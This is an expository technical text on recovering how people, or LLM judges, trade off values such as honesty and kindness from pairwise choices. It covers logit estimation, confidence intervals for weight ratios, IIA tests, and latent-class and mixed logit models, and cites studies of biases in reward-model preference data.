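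Harder pairs may reveal how many points of kindness the agent will give up for one point of honesty. The analyst can make the less honest reply 20 or 50 points kinder, or shrink the honesty gap to the omission of a trivial flaw. If the agent starts to split evenly at 25 points to one, the ratio is about 25. But the rating scale may be too short to reach that point, and an agent that follows an absolute rule, such as never choosing the less honest reply, has no finite ratio. No finite experiment can distinguish such a rule from a very high ratio, so the analyst should report the largest gain in kindness per point of honesty that the agent refused.

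Other weights may still be recoverable. Someone who never accepts a lie may care a great deal about kindness when two replies are equally honest, and their choices between such replies can show how they trade kindness against brevity. It may also help to split honesty into two attributes, outright falsehood and how much criticism the reply includes, because people may treat only the first as absolute.

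Pairs in which one reply is better on every attribute cause a milder form of the same problem, because consistently choosing the better reply shows little more than that the weights are not negative. Buchanan and Foster excluded these pairs from the estimation and used them to check whether the models responded sensibly to the attributes, and all twelve models passed.

### Collecting the answers

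The analyst must decide whether people may decline to choose. *Understanding women's preferences for long-acting reversible contraceptives in Gondar, Ethiopia* used a forced choice between two options to study trade-offs and avoid losing answers. *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* added a "neither" option. Forced choice is usually more efficient for estimating a ratio of weights. But a labeler who thinks neither reply should go to the user still has to pick one, and a developer could mistake that for approval. An opt-out gives the analyst a reference point for when a reply is worse than none, and abstentions can also help separate disagreement from noise.

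Position can affect choices too. Buchanan and Foster showed every pair twice with the positions swapped, a precaution that matters because language models often favor one position. Suppose reply A has a true advantage of 0.3 over B in log odds, and being listed first adds 0.2. A's apparent advantage is 0.5 when it is listed first and 0.1 when B is, and the average of the two is the true 0.3. Several wordings of each pair help prevent a weight from reflecting a single phrase, and shuffling the questions spreads any effect of fatigue across them.

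The information formula gives a planned number of answers, but online studies can also stop early. Checking ordinary confidence intervals every day and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false findings. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) uses wider intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. In the paper's tests, studies often stopped early, and the average reduction in sample size frequently exceeded 25%. The method targets average changes in choice probability, so it would need adapting for ratios of logit weights.

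If a language model answers in place of people, the choice of pairs can also mix the model's biases into the estimated weights. Suppose the judge favors long replies, and the honest reply is the longer one in most of the selected pairs. Its answers then combine the weight on honesty with its preference for length. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, select pairs by how much information they provide about human preferences after allowing for such a bias. In tests with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the average loss from using the learned reward was 29.1% lower than with a design that ignored the bias. They also prove that their design can do worse than one that ignores the bias if the analyst has modeled the bias badly.

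### Preference data collected for other purposes

AI developers could fit weights to the large collections of choices they already have instead of designing new ones. Economists could do the same with market data, but Carson et al. (1994) name the lack of variation in market attributes as a principal reason for running choice experiments.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of truthfulness and instruction-following in the UltraFeedback dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the dataset to build training sets in which this correlation ranged from 0 to 0.9, and labeled them with a known reward that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. At a correlation of 0.6, the trained model was right on 67.8% of new pairs like those in training, but on only 59.7% of pairs where the two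 attributes were negatively correlated. Those pairs were harder even with no correlation in training, when the gap was about 5 points, but the gap grew to about 10 points at a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy on pairs like those in training hardly changed, so testing only on such pairs would not have revealed the problem.

Unmeasured features are a worse problem, because they bias the weights no matter how large the sample is. Suppose each point of honesty in a dataset comes with 50 extra words, and labelers value detail, so that 50 extra words add 0.2 to utility. An analyst who doesn't measure length will estimate an honesty weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6, and a ratio of honesty to kindness of 2.7 instead of 2.

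Recent studies find many such links in reward data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer used a list format, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. Compared with this sample, their rewritten pairs, which changed one feature at a time, showed a substantially higher correlation between formatting and human choices and a lower one for jargon. The existing data were therefore a poor guide to the effect of either feature on its own, although the features may also have been more noticeable in the rewritten pairs.

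Flattery, which an analyst might easily score as kindness, is also correlated with other features. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, so a labeler who only likes brevity would seem to like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred responses in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so the labeler may have been rewarding accuracy in those cases.

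Correcting for one feature may not be enough. *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of how people judge descriptions of emotion, found that the identity of the AI system that wrote each description, on its own, predicted people's choices better than length did. A weight on warmth could therefore include the effects of everything else that distinguishes a warm system from a cold one. Statistically removing style could also remove real differences in quality, because the better systems may also write in a distinctive style.

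*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) is more reassuring. It finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have only a limited influence on preference. But a weak overall association does not rule out bias. If honest replies are longer, and labelers like honesty but dislike length, the two effects can cancel, making length look irrelevant even though it lowers the estimated weight on honesty.

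Different kinds of people may also answer different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that users often write the prompts whose responses they judge. Medical experts ask more technical questions, get more technical answers, and may like technical detail more than other people do. In a well-known dataset, labelers judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set for harmlessness. The researchers trained models on data with this split, and the models were right less than 55% of the time when applying either standard to the other set of prompts. Giving each labeler a random selection of prompts would break the link between the labeler and the kind of prompt.

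## Estimating the weights and testing the model's form

Once people have answered, the analyst usually fits the weights by maximum likelihood, looking for the h and k that make those answers most probable. The probability of the whole set of answers is a product with one factor per answer, so analysts work with its logarithm, which is a sum:

ln L(h, k) = Σ [ y × ln P(A) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P(A)) ]

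Here y is 1 if the labeler picked reply A and 0 if they picked B, and P(A) comes from the logit formula for that pair. An answer with a 90% probability under the model lowers the sum by about 0.1, and one with a 5% probability lowers it by about 3. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) points out that the logit log-likelihood is concave everywhere, so the sum has a single peak.

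At the maximum, the sum of x × (y − P(A)) over all answers is zero for each attribute difference x. The total honesty advantage of the replies people chose therefore equals the total the fitted model predicts, and the same holds for kindness. The procedure matches only these totals, so if utility isn't really a weighted sum, it still returns weights that reproduce them but can predict choices in individual pairs badly.

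*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) shows that preference fine-tuning is essentially the same calculation, with the language model's parameters in place of h and k. DPO maximizes the likelihood under the Bradley-Terry formula. When a labeler picks the best of several replies, that choice's factor in the likelihood comes from the many-option logit instead.

### Two questions solved by hand

In question 1, reply A is one point more honest, reply B is one point kinder, and labelers choose A 57.4% of the time. In question 2, A is again one point more honest, but B is three points kinder, and A's share falls to 42.6%. The log odds are 0.3 and −0.3, so

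h − k = 0.3
h − 3k = −0.3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2k = 0.6. The kindness weight is therefore 0.3 and the honesty weight 0.6. These weights reproduce both percentages exactly, and no other weights would make the answers more probable, so they are the maximum likelihood estimates.

Suppose each question had 200 answers. The standard error of a log odds is 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), which is 0.143 for both questions. The kindness weight is half the difference between the two log odds, so its standard error is 0.143 × √0.5, or about 0.10. The honesty weight is 1.5 times the first log odds minus half the second, and its standard error is 0.143 × √2.5, or about 0.23.

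These figures assume independent answers. Ten people who each answer 20 times provide less information about labelers in general than 200 people who each answer once. Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent either. Tang and Feng report that the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, had labelers rank several responses per prompt and then converted each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and counting them as six independent answers makes the standard errors too small.

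The trade-off ratio h/k is 2. To find its standard error, analysts commonly use the delta method, which replaces the curved function h/k with a straight-line approximation at the estimates. With r for the ratio, the formula is

SE(r) ≈ √(var(h) − 2r × cov(h, k) + r² × var(k)) / k

The estimated weights have variances of 0.0511 for honesty and 0.0102 for kindness, and their covariance is 0.0205. These give the ratio a standard error of 0.34 and a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.66. In percentage terms, the ratio is more precise than either weight, with a standard error of 17% against 38% for honesty and 34% for kindness. The errors in the two weights are strongly correlated, so an overestimate of one usually comes with an overestimate of the other, and the ratio changes less.

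### Ratios with a denominator near zero

When the data can't rule out a kindness weight of zero, the ratio is unstable and the straight-line approximation fails, but the delta method still returns a finite interval. Bolduc, Khalaf and Yelou (2010), in *Identification robust confidence set methods for inference on parameter ratios*, warn that such intervals can be unreliable even in large samples, and they recommend variants of a method that Fieller proposed in 1940. The analyst tests each candidate ratio r without dividing by k, by checking whether h − rk differs significantly from zero, and keeps every r for which it does not.

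With 200 answers per question, Fieller's interval runs from 1.12 to 2.88, somewhat wider than the delta interval. If the same percentages came from 50 answers per question, the delta method would give 0.68 to 3.32, but Fieller's method would not exclude any ratio. Fieller's result better reflects the evidence because, with so few answers, 57.4% and 42.6% could both come from coin tosses, and people who answer by tossing coins have no trade-off ratio. When the honesty weight is clearly positive but the kindness weight might be zero, Fieller's set contains all ratios above some positive number and all those below some negative number. In that case, k/h is easier to report.

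Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, argue that the correct standard error of the usual ratio is undefined, because the estimate doesn't rule out a denominator arbitrarily close to zero. They propose writing the cost coefficient as an exponential, which fixes its sign. Here that would mean writing k = exp(c). This is reasonable for cost if everyone agrees that people dislike paying, but an analyst who wants to know whether labelers value kindness at all would be assuming that they do. Fieller's method isn't a complete solution either. *Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* reports that both methods often fail in small samples, where the estimates can be biased and their distributions skewed.

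### Testing the weighted sum

Two weights can fit any two percentages, including those from questions 1 and 2, so testing the model requires a third question. In this question, A is one point more honest and B is two points kinder, and A's kindness rating is the same as in the first two questions. The fitted weights predict an even split.

Suppose that with 1,000 answers to each question, labelers choose A only 43% of the time. The log odds are −0.28 instead of 0, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. Making B two points kinder instead of one lowers A's log odds by 0.58, while making it three points kinder lowers them by only another 0.02. Labelers apparently want a reply to be kind enough and don't care much about kindness beyond that. The ratio of 2 is then an average over two very different trade-offs, and the analyst should report them separately.

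An analyst can add the square of kindness to the model to capture gradual curvature, or give each level of kindness its own coefficient to capture a sudden threshold. Prices have a well-known threshold at zero, where a product becomes free, and *Capturing zero-price effects in stated choice surveys* examines its implications for estimates of willingness to pay. Honesty may have a similar threshold between a reply with no false statements and a reply with a single small falsehood.

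Values can also interact. With a term m × honesty × kindness in the utility, an extra point of honesty is worth h + m × kindness. If h is 0.6 and m is 0.1, that point is worth 0.6 in a reply with a kindness rating of 0 and 0.9 in a reply rated 3. Honesty may be worth more in a kind reply because writers take criticism more seriously when it comes with some warmth. To estimate m, the analyst needs pairs at different overall levels of honesty and kindness, since the same differences in ratings can produce different choices at different levels. The interaction also changes the meaning of h, which becomes the weight on honesty when kindness is zero and therefore depends on where the raters placed zero on the kindness scale.

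The analyst can test each added term with a log-likelihood comparison like the one Swait and Louviere used for groups. Testing many terms will turn up some that fit only by chance, so it's safer to hold back some questions and predict the answers to them. The held-back questions should involve trade-offs that the model hasn't seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models did about equally well on familiar pairs whether or not they had learned the two values properly, and the failures showed up only on pairs with a different pattern of attributes. The analyst should also compare predicted percentages with observed ones, because even someone who knew the exact weights could correctly guess only 57.4% of the individual answers to question 1.

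The information matrix test is a more general check because the analyst doesn't have to name a suspected error. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* extends it to choices among several options. Analysts can compute the precision of the weights from the curvature of the log-likelihood or from how much its slope varies between answers, and the two results should agree if the model is right. A disagreement may mean that people differ in their weights, but it doesn't show how to fix the model.

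### Adding a third reply

In a standard illustration of IIA, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus. The transit company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. In lecture notes from Purdue University, the logit model gives each of the three options 33%, so the share of driving drops from 50% to 33%. It should stay at 50%, with the two buses splitting the rest.

The same thing can happen with near-duplicate replies, which are common when a developer samples several answers from one chatbot. Suppose A wins 57.4% of the time against B, and the developer adds a lightly reworded copy of B. Logit predicts that A's share will fall to 40.3%. But the people who wanted A probably still want it, leaving the two versions of B to split the rest at about 21.3% each. An analyst who fits logit to these three-way choices will compare 57.4 with 21.3 and estimate A's utility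 advantage at 1.0 instead of 0.3. That error passes into the weights on honesty and kindness.

Hausman and McFadden test for such failures by estimating the weights twice, once from the full menu and once without one of the options, using only people who chose something else. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance. With a single weight the test statistic is

T = (estimate from reduced menu − estimate from full menu)² / (reduced-menu variance − full-menu variance)

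Under IIA, the full-menu estimate is the most precise available, so the variance of the difference between the two estimates equals the difference between their variances. With several weights, T is the matrix version of the same formula and follows a chi-squared distribution.

They applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. In the full model, households gave an extra dollar a year in running costs only as much weight as 81 cents on the purchase price, which implies a discount rate of about 120% a year. When the researchers dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient on running costs almost tripled and the implied discount rate fell to about 40%. T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, enough to reject the model at the 99% level. The model's false assumption about substitution had distorted the estimated trade-off between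 running costs and purchase price by a factor of nearly three.

Hausman and McFadden caution that a rejection of IIA may instead mean the analyst has chosen the wrong variables. IIA can also fail because two agents with different weights made the choices. If near-duplicates are the cause, a nested logit that groups them together may solve the problem. Pairwise data cannot show an IIA failure directly, because no choice includes a third option.

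### If the shape of the noise is unknown

Every estimate so far has relied on the logit curve to turn percentages into utility gaps. Charles Manski showed in 1975 that an analyst can learn about the weights without knowing the curve. He assumed only that the noise in each pair has a median of zero, so it is equally likely to favor either reply. Komarova (2026) explains in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* that, under this assumption, a choice share above one half reveals which option has the higher systematic utility, but not by how much.

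Question 1 then implies only that h is greater than k, and question 2 that h is less than 3k, so the trade-off ratio h/k is between 1 and 3. If labelers split evenly on a question that trades one point of honesty against two of kindness, the ratio would be exactly 2, but a different ratio would need a different question. To identify the ratio whatever its value, at least one attribute has to vary continuously over a wide range. *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) gives the formal condition that one attribute has a positive density everywhere and the attributes are not exact linear combinations of one another. Price or length comes close to varying this way, but ratings on a five-point scale usually leave an interval of possible ratios.

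Manski's maximum score estimator picks the weights that give the chosen reply the higher V in as many pairs as possible. It allows the spread of the noise to differ from pair to pair, a difference that would bias a logit model. But *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) notes that it recovers weights only up to scale and can't be used to calculate how much a change in an attribute would change the choice probability. Its error also shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times as many for a logit model.

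Manski and Thompson's simulations suggest that maximum score is worth using when the spread of the noise may vary with the attribute. Such variation sometimes badly distorted the logit estimates, and in one setup the estimate had the wrong sign. Giving the noise a non-logistic shape did little harm. In the two settings where the spread varied most, the logit's typical error was between 1.1 and 9.4 times that of maximum score. When the spread was constant, maximum score's error was 1.2 to 2 times the logit's. Manski and Thompson recommend running both and trusting the logit if the two roughly agree. Their simulations had only one attribute and a constant, so these figures may not carry over to a study with five or six values.

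Logit can also estimate the ratios of the weights correctly even when its curve is wrong. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a family of smooth criteria that includes the logistic one. The choice probability must depend on the attributes only through their weighted sum, and the attributes must satisfy a linearity condition (joint normality is sufficient). Precision then improves at the usual square-root rate. A hand-built design with a few fixed levels may not meet these conditions.

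The median assumption is weaker than the logit but can still be false. Suppose a labeler reads only reply B in 20% of cases and then always picks it. If the two replies are equally good, A wins half of the other 80%, or 40% overall, so A would be the better reply if it won 45%. Komarova shows that limited attention can move the threshold away from 50% like this. With three or more options, opposite rankings can produce the same percentages unless the chances of noticing each option satisfy strict balance conditions.

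*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies related ideas to fine-tuning. With the usual KL penalty, the reward gap between two responses equals λ × t, where t is the difference in how much the trained model has raised the log probability of each response. The chance that labelers prefer the first response is F(λt), and Kallus leaves the curve F unknown. Since F can absorb λ, the choices depend on the trained model only through t, which makes this a single-index model. One of his methods finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate model and picks the candidate with the highest likelihood.

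Even when the curve is unknown, sufficiently varied responses determine t up to its scale. For any three responses, the gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the other two gaps, and a transformation that always preserves such sums can only multiply every gap by a constant. A limit on how far the model may move from its starting point settles the scale. Kallus aims to learn a good model rather than interpretable weights, and he assumes that F is the same for every prompt. That assumption fails if labelers are much noisier about poems than about arithmetic, while Manski's assumption could still hold.

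If we also drop the assumption that utility is a weighted sum, the data may support only a wide range of estimates. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, reanalyzed a survey about restoring streams and forests in the southern Appalachians. He assumed that more of each good thing is never worse, along with mild conditions on the shape of utility, and looked for the preferences that explained each household's choices with the smallest errors. The average household's willingness to pay for a set of improvements could then lie anywhere from $44 to $210. A mixed logit, which lets weights vary between households, gave an estimate of $49, but much of that apparent precision came from the model's assumptions.

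### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

If A is the more honest reply, raising h always raises the predicted chance of choosing it. Models in which a parameter changes the curvature of the utility function don't always have this property. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) gives the example of a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. In a standard model, the utility of m dollars is m^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω), where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. People with ω below 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5.

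If the analyst adds logit noise to these utilities, the chance of choosing the gamble falls as ω rises, reaching about 22% at ω = 0.75, and then climbs. This is because a higher ω also shrinks the utilities, and eventually the gap between the two options is so small that the choice is mostly random. At ω = 3 the chance is about 39%, the same as at ω = 0.26. An analyst who observes 39% cannot tell whether the person is slightly or extremely averse to risk, even with unlimited answers to this question.

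Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every such pair of gambles in the usual models with independent noise. They fix this by putting the noise on ω instead of on the utilities. The person then chooses the gamble whenever their momentary ω is below 0.19, which becomes less likely as their average ω rises. In experimental data on 253 people, this change raised the estimate of risk aversion from 0.66 to 0.75, and from 1.46 to 1.87 among the most risk-averse. Researchers who estimate how cautious a person or a language model is should plot the predicted choice probability against the parameter before trusting the estimate.

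### Weights and average marginal component effects

Researchers who run conjoint surveys, where people compare profiles with randomly varied attributes, usually report the average marginal component effect (AMCE) instead of weights. The AMCE is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute moves from one level to another, averaged over people and all the other attributes in the design. Researchers can estimate it from differences in percentages, without assuming a utility function or a noise distribution. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, reported effects of this kind.

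An average marginal component effect (AMCE) is not a value weight, because it also depends on scale and on the other attributes. With an honesty weight of 0.6, one extra point of honesty raises a reply's chance of being chosen from 50% to 64.6% if the two replies are otherwise equal. If the other reply is 8 points kinder and the kindness weight is 0.3, the same point raises the chance only from 8.3% to 14.2%. A survey with more lopsided pairs would therefore produce a smaller AMCE for honesty, even with the same respondents.

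The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik object that the AMCE mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so it can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Suppose each reply is randomly either frank or vague, and either warm or cold. Sixty of 100 labelers choose the warmer reply, and the franker one if both are equally warm. The other forty choose the vaguer reply, and use warmth only to break ties. For the sixty, frankness matters only in the half of pairs where warmth is equal. It raises a reply's chance of being chosen by 50 percentage points in those pairs, or 25 points on average across all pairs. For the forty, frankness lowers that chance by 50 points on average. The AMCE is therefore 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points, even though 60% of the labelers prefer the franker of two equally warm replies.

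Kirk Bansak and his coauthors reply that this is the right number for an election. A candidate's vote share depends on how many voters an attribute sways, and voters who care intensely about it are easier to sway. In the example, a developer who makes a reply franker should expect it to win 5 percentage points less often. The AMCE is therefore a good guide to which replies will win under a particular mix of alternatives. But the developer can't learn from it how much warmth a labeler would give up for frankness, or that the labelers fall into two groups who want opposite things.

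## Modeling people who weigh values differently

No single set of weights describes both the sixty labelers who put warmth first and the forty who put vagueness first. An analyst who suspects such differences can let the weights vary between people and estimate how they vary. This is difficult because people can differ in their values, in how consistently they act on them, or both.

Two invented populations, P and Q, show the contrast. Each consists of two equally large halves.

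| Group | Honesty weight | Kindness weight | Chooses A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, first half | 0.2 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| P, second half | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Q, first half | 0.9 | 0 | 85.8% |
| Q, second half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 23.1% |

The average weights are 0.6 and 0.3 in both populations, the same as Ruth's. Everyone in P treats one point of honesty as worth two points of kindness, and the two halves differ only in the scale of their weights. In Q, one half ignores kindness, and the other half treats one point of kindness as worth two points of honesty. Clearer instructions might make P's labelers more consistent, but no instructions would settle whose values a developer should follow in Q. Reply A wins 57.4% of the time in P and 54.5% in Q, so the developer can hardly tell from the overall result which population they have.

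Every model below starts from the likelihood of one person's whole sequence of answers. For a person with weights h and k, this is a product with one factor per question:

L(h, k) = P₁(h, k) × P₂(h, k) × … × P_T(h, k)

Each factor is the logit probability of the answer the person gave. The models differ in how they treat h and k, which the analyst doesn't observe.

### Weights that depend on known traits

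The simplest approach lets the weights depend on something the analyst has measured about each labeler. Let z be 1 for labelers who have published fiction and 0 for everyone else, and write h = h₀ + h₁z and k = k₀ + k₁z. The analyst estimates the four coefficients by ordinary maximum likelihood. Utility is still linear in them, so the likelihood still has a single peak.

This works only as well as the traits predict tastes. If both halves of Q contained the same share of writers, h₁ and k₁ would be zero and the analyst would see one group with average tastes. In *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component*, Sfeir, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) warn that the approach can give false conclusions and wrong forecasts when tastes vary for unmeasured reasons.

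It also matters where the trait enters the formula. Suppose w is the ratio of honesty to kindness for an average labeler, and experience changes it to w/ρ. The analyst could write

V = k × (w × honesty + ρ × kindness)

or

V = k × ((w/ρ) × honesty + kindness)

Both versions imply the same trade-off ratio for every labeler, but the first multiplies all utilities by an extra factor of ρ. Hess shows that they are different models and will generally fit the data differently. An analyst can tell them apart only by assuming that the noise has the same spread for everyone.

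### Latent class models

A latent class model assumes a few unobserved groups, each with its own weights. If class c contains a share π_c of people, one person's likelihood is

L = Σ π_c × P₁(h_c, k_c) × … × P_T(h_c, k_c)

with the sum running over the classes. The analyst estimates the shares and each class's weights. The shares can also depend on traits, usually through a second logit formula.

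Suppose half of all labelers are like Omar, who chooses A over B 64.6% of the time, and half are like Jill, who does so 23.1% of the time. One labeler judges three pairs with the same rating gaps as A and B, and picks the more honest reply each time. The likelihood of these three answers is 0.5 × 0.646³ + 0.5 × 0.231³, or about 14.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so the chance that this labeler belongs to Omar's class is about 96%. If the same answers had come from three different labelers, their likelihood would be only 8.4%, because each labeler could independently belong to either class. This difference lets us estimate the classes from the correlation among each labeler's answers.

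Analysts often fit these models with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts from guessed weights and shares and calculates each person's chance of belonging to each class, as in the example. It then refits a logit model for each class, counting each person's answers in proportion to their chance of belonging to that class, and updates the shares. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

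The algorithm may stop at a local optimum, a peak that is not the highest one, so analysts run it from many starting points and keep the best result. They also have to choose the number of classes. Sfeir and colleagues note that too few can oversimplify the differences between people. Each extra class improves the fit to the existing data, but it may contain only a handful of people. If they all always chose the more honest reply, the estimated weights for that class would grow without limit. Analysts can more safely judge an extra class by whether it improves predictions for people they left out of the fitting.

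### Mixed logit

A mixed logit lets weights vary continuously. The analyst picks a type of distribution, f, and estimates its parameters, typically the average of each weight, its standard deviation, and the correlations between weights. The likelihood replaces the sum over classes with an integral:

L = ∫ P₁(h, k) × … × P_T(h, k) × f(h, k) dh dk

This integral has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it. The program draws several hundred pairs of weights from f, calculates the probability of the person's whole sequence of choices for each pair, and averages the results. It then adjusts the parameters of f to raise the total log-likelihood.

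The choice of distribution can produce absurd results. Hess and Rose reanalyzed a 2004 Danish survey in which 2,197 travelers made up to eight choices between a faster and a cheaper route. With independent normal distributions, the estimated time coefficient had a mean of −0.109 and a standard deviation of 0.286. This implies that about 35% of travelers would prefer a longer journey, other things being equal. A similar calculation for cost implies that 9% would prefer to pay more.

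A lognormal distribution avoids this when the analyst applies it to the negative of time and cost, because its values are always positive. In the Danish data, it also raised the log-likelihood by about 200 with the same number of parameters. But some labelers may find warm replies patronizing and prefer colder ones, and a lognormal weight on kindness would rule them out by assumption.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, point out that the average of a ratio is undefined if the distribution of its denominator overlaps zero, as a normal distribution always does. Averaging simulated ratios still produces a number, but it depends on how close to zero the denominator's draws happened to fall. The median ratio doesn't have this problem.

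### Hierarchical Bayes

Hierarchical Bayes usually refers to the same model as mixed logit, fitted in a way that also estimates each person's weights. The analyst adds prior distributions for the averages and covariances of the weights in the population. The computer then alternates between drawing weights for each person, given that person's answers and the current population distribution, and drawing a new population distribution, given everyone's current weights. After many rounds, the draws show which weights and population distributions are plausible given the data and the priors.

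The method pulls each person's estimate towards the population average. Suppose a labeler's own answers suggest an honesty weight of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.6, while weights in the population average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives

(1.2/0.36 + 0.6/0.09) / (1/0.36 + 1/0.09) = 0.72

With 16 times as many answers, the standard error would fall to 0.15 and the estimate would be 1.08. This pull towards the average makes estimates for people with few answers much less erratic, but it can also hide a disagreement. If the analyst assumed a normal distribution for Q, most people would appear to be near the average of 0.6 and 0.3, where nobody is, and the estimates for people with few answers would move towards it the most.

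Hess and Train recommend Bayesian methods for models with many parameters, because with these methods, estimating all the correlations takes no longer than assuming there are none. With enough data and under mild conditions, the results match those from maximum likelihood. With data from only a few people, the results depend on the priors. They may also depend on the starting values if the analyst stops the estimation too early.

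### What unlimited data would reveal

All of these models restrict the distribution of weights in some way. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) prove in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that choices can reveal the distribution without such restrictions if the random part of utility follows the logit model. The attributes need to vary only over a small range, whereas earlier results needed at least one attribute with a very large range.

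A small range of attribute values is enough because mixed logit probabilities are so smooth that their exact shape over a short interval determines their shape everywhere, just as three points determine a parabola. The result therefore depends heavily on the logit assumption, and it needs attributes that vary continuously, unlike ratings on a five-point scale. People's weights must also be unrelated to the options they see. This condition fails when medical experts write the technical prompts whose answers they judge.

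In the standard setup for these results, people can choose none of the options, but pairwise comparisons usually don't allow this. If half the labelers had an honesty weight of 1 and the other half −1, they would split evenly on every pair that differed only in honesty, just as people who didn't care about honesty would. Collecting several answers from each labeler would distinguish the two groups, as would knowing that nobody dislikes honesty.

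Even an identified distribution can be slow to learn. In *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Escanciano (2020) proves that if the distribution is unrestricted, no well-behaved estimator can reach the usual square-root rate for the share of people whose weight falls below some threshold, or for quantiles such as the median weight.

Suppose a developer wants to know the share of labelers whose honesty weight is below 0.5. An estimator with the usual precision needs a function of a labeler's answers that averages 1 for everyone below 0.5 and 0 for everyone above it. But choice probabilities change smoothly with the weight, so the average of any such function does too and cannot jump at 0.5. Labelers with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 choose C over D 62.0% and 62.5% of the time, and no fixed number of answers per labeler would reliably place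 every labeler on the correct side of 0.5. The same problem affects the share of labelers who care more about kindness than honesty, which a developer may want to know.

Assuming a normal distribution, or a few classes whose weights are known in advance, restores the usual precision. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate generally converges on the wrong share. Escanciano recommends a flexible distribution whose detail grows with the sample, and a penalty that stops the estimates from fluctuating wildly. Analysts should report how much the answer changes when they try another distribution.

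### Why flexibility is not identification

Many papers justify mixed logit by citing McFadden and Kenneth Train's 2000 theorem that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem holds for utilities from a rich class, such as high-degree polynomials in the attributes. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) points out that models with linear utility are only a subclass of these.

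Linear weights can fail to fit choices among just three replies. Suppose one reply has 2 points of honesty and none of kindness, another has the reverse, and a third has 1 point of each. For any weights, the utility of the balanced reply is halfway between the other two. A mixed logit with only these two weights can therefore never give it more than a third of the choices, however the weights are distributed across labelers. If 60% of labelers chose the balanced reply, the analyst would need another term, such as honesty × kindness.

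Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) show in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* that, for a fixed set of options, a linear mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across menus if and only if no option's attributes are a weighted average of the others'. The weights must sum to 1 but may be negative. With n options, this condition usually requires at least n − 1 attributes. In sales data on four DVDs described by two characteristics, they found that the model could not closely approximate half of all possible preference rankings.

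McFadden and Train's theorem guarantees that some mixed logit comes close to the observed choices, but several quite different distributions of weights might do so, and the fitted one may not be the true one. Making the model more flexible can also make identification harder. Iaria and Wang (2024), in *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand*, note that McFadden and Train's theorem relies on interactions between attributes, while the identification proof by Fox and colleagues rules them out. Iaria and Wang extend a later result that allows interactions, but the analyst must first be able to learn from the data how choice shares respond as the average utility of each option shifts over some range. An analyst who cites McFadden and Train for flexibility and Fox and colleagues for identification may be describing two different models.

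### Inconsistent people or different values

In 2010, a group of marketing researchers and economists argued that much of the variation in estimated weights was really variation in scale, with some people simply choosing more randomly than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) introduced a model, G-MNL, meant to account for both. In it, the honesty weight of person n is

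h_n = c_n × h + (g + (1 − g) × c_n) × d_n

Here h is the average weight, d_n is the person's deviation from it, and c_n is the person's scale, a positive random number that also multiplies their other weights. g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 0 the formula becomes c_n × (h + d_n), so scale multiplies both the average weight and the deviation. At g = 1 scale multiplies only the average weight. Researchers soon used the model to report how much people differed in consistency and how much in taste.

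Hess and Rose argue that choices cannot separate differences in scale from differences in weights, because they identify only the product of the two. A model with a separate random scale implies a joint distribution of these products. A mixed logit with correlated weights can use that distribution directly, in which case both models assign the same probability to every sequence of answers.

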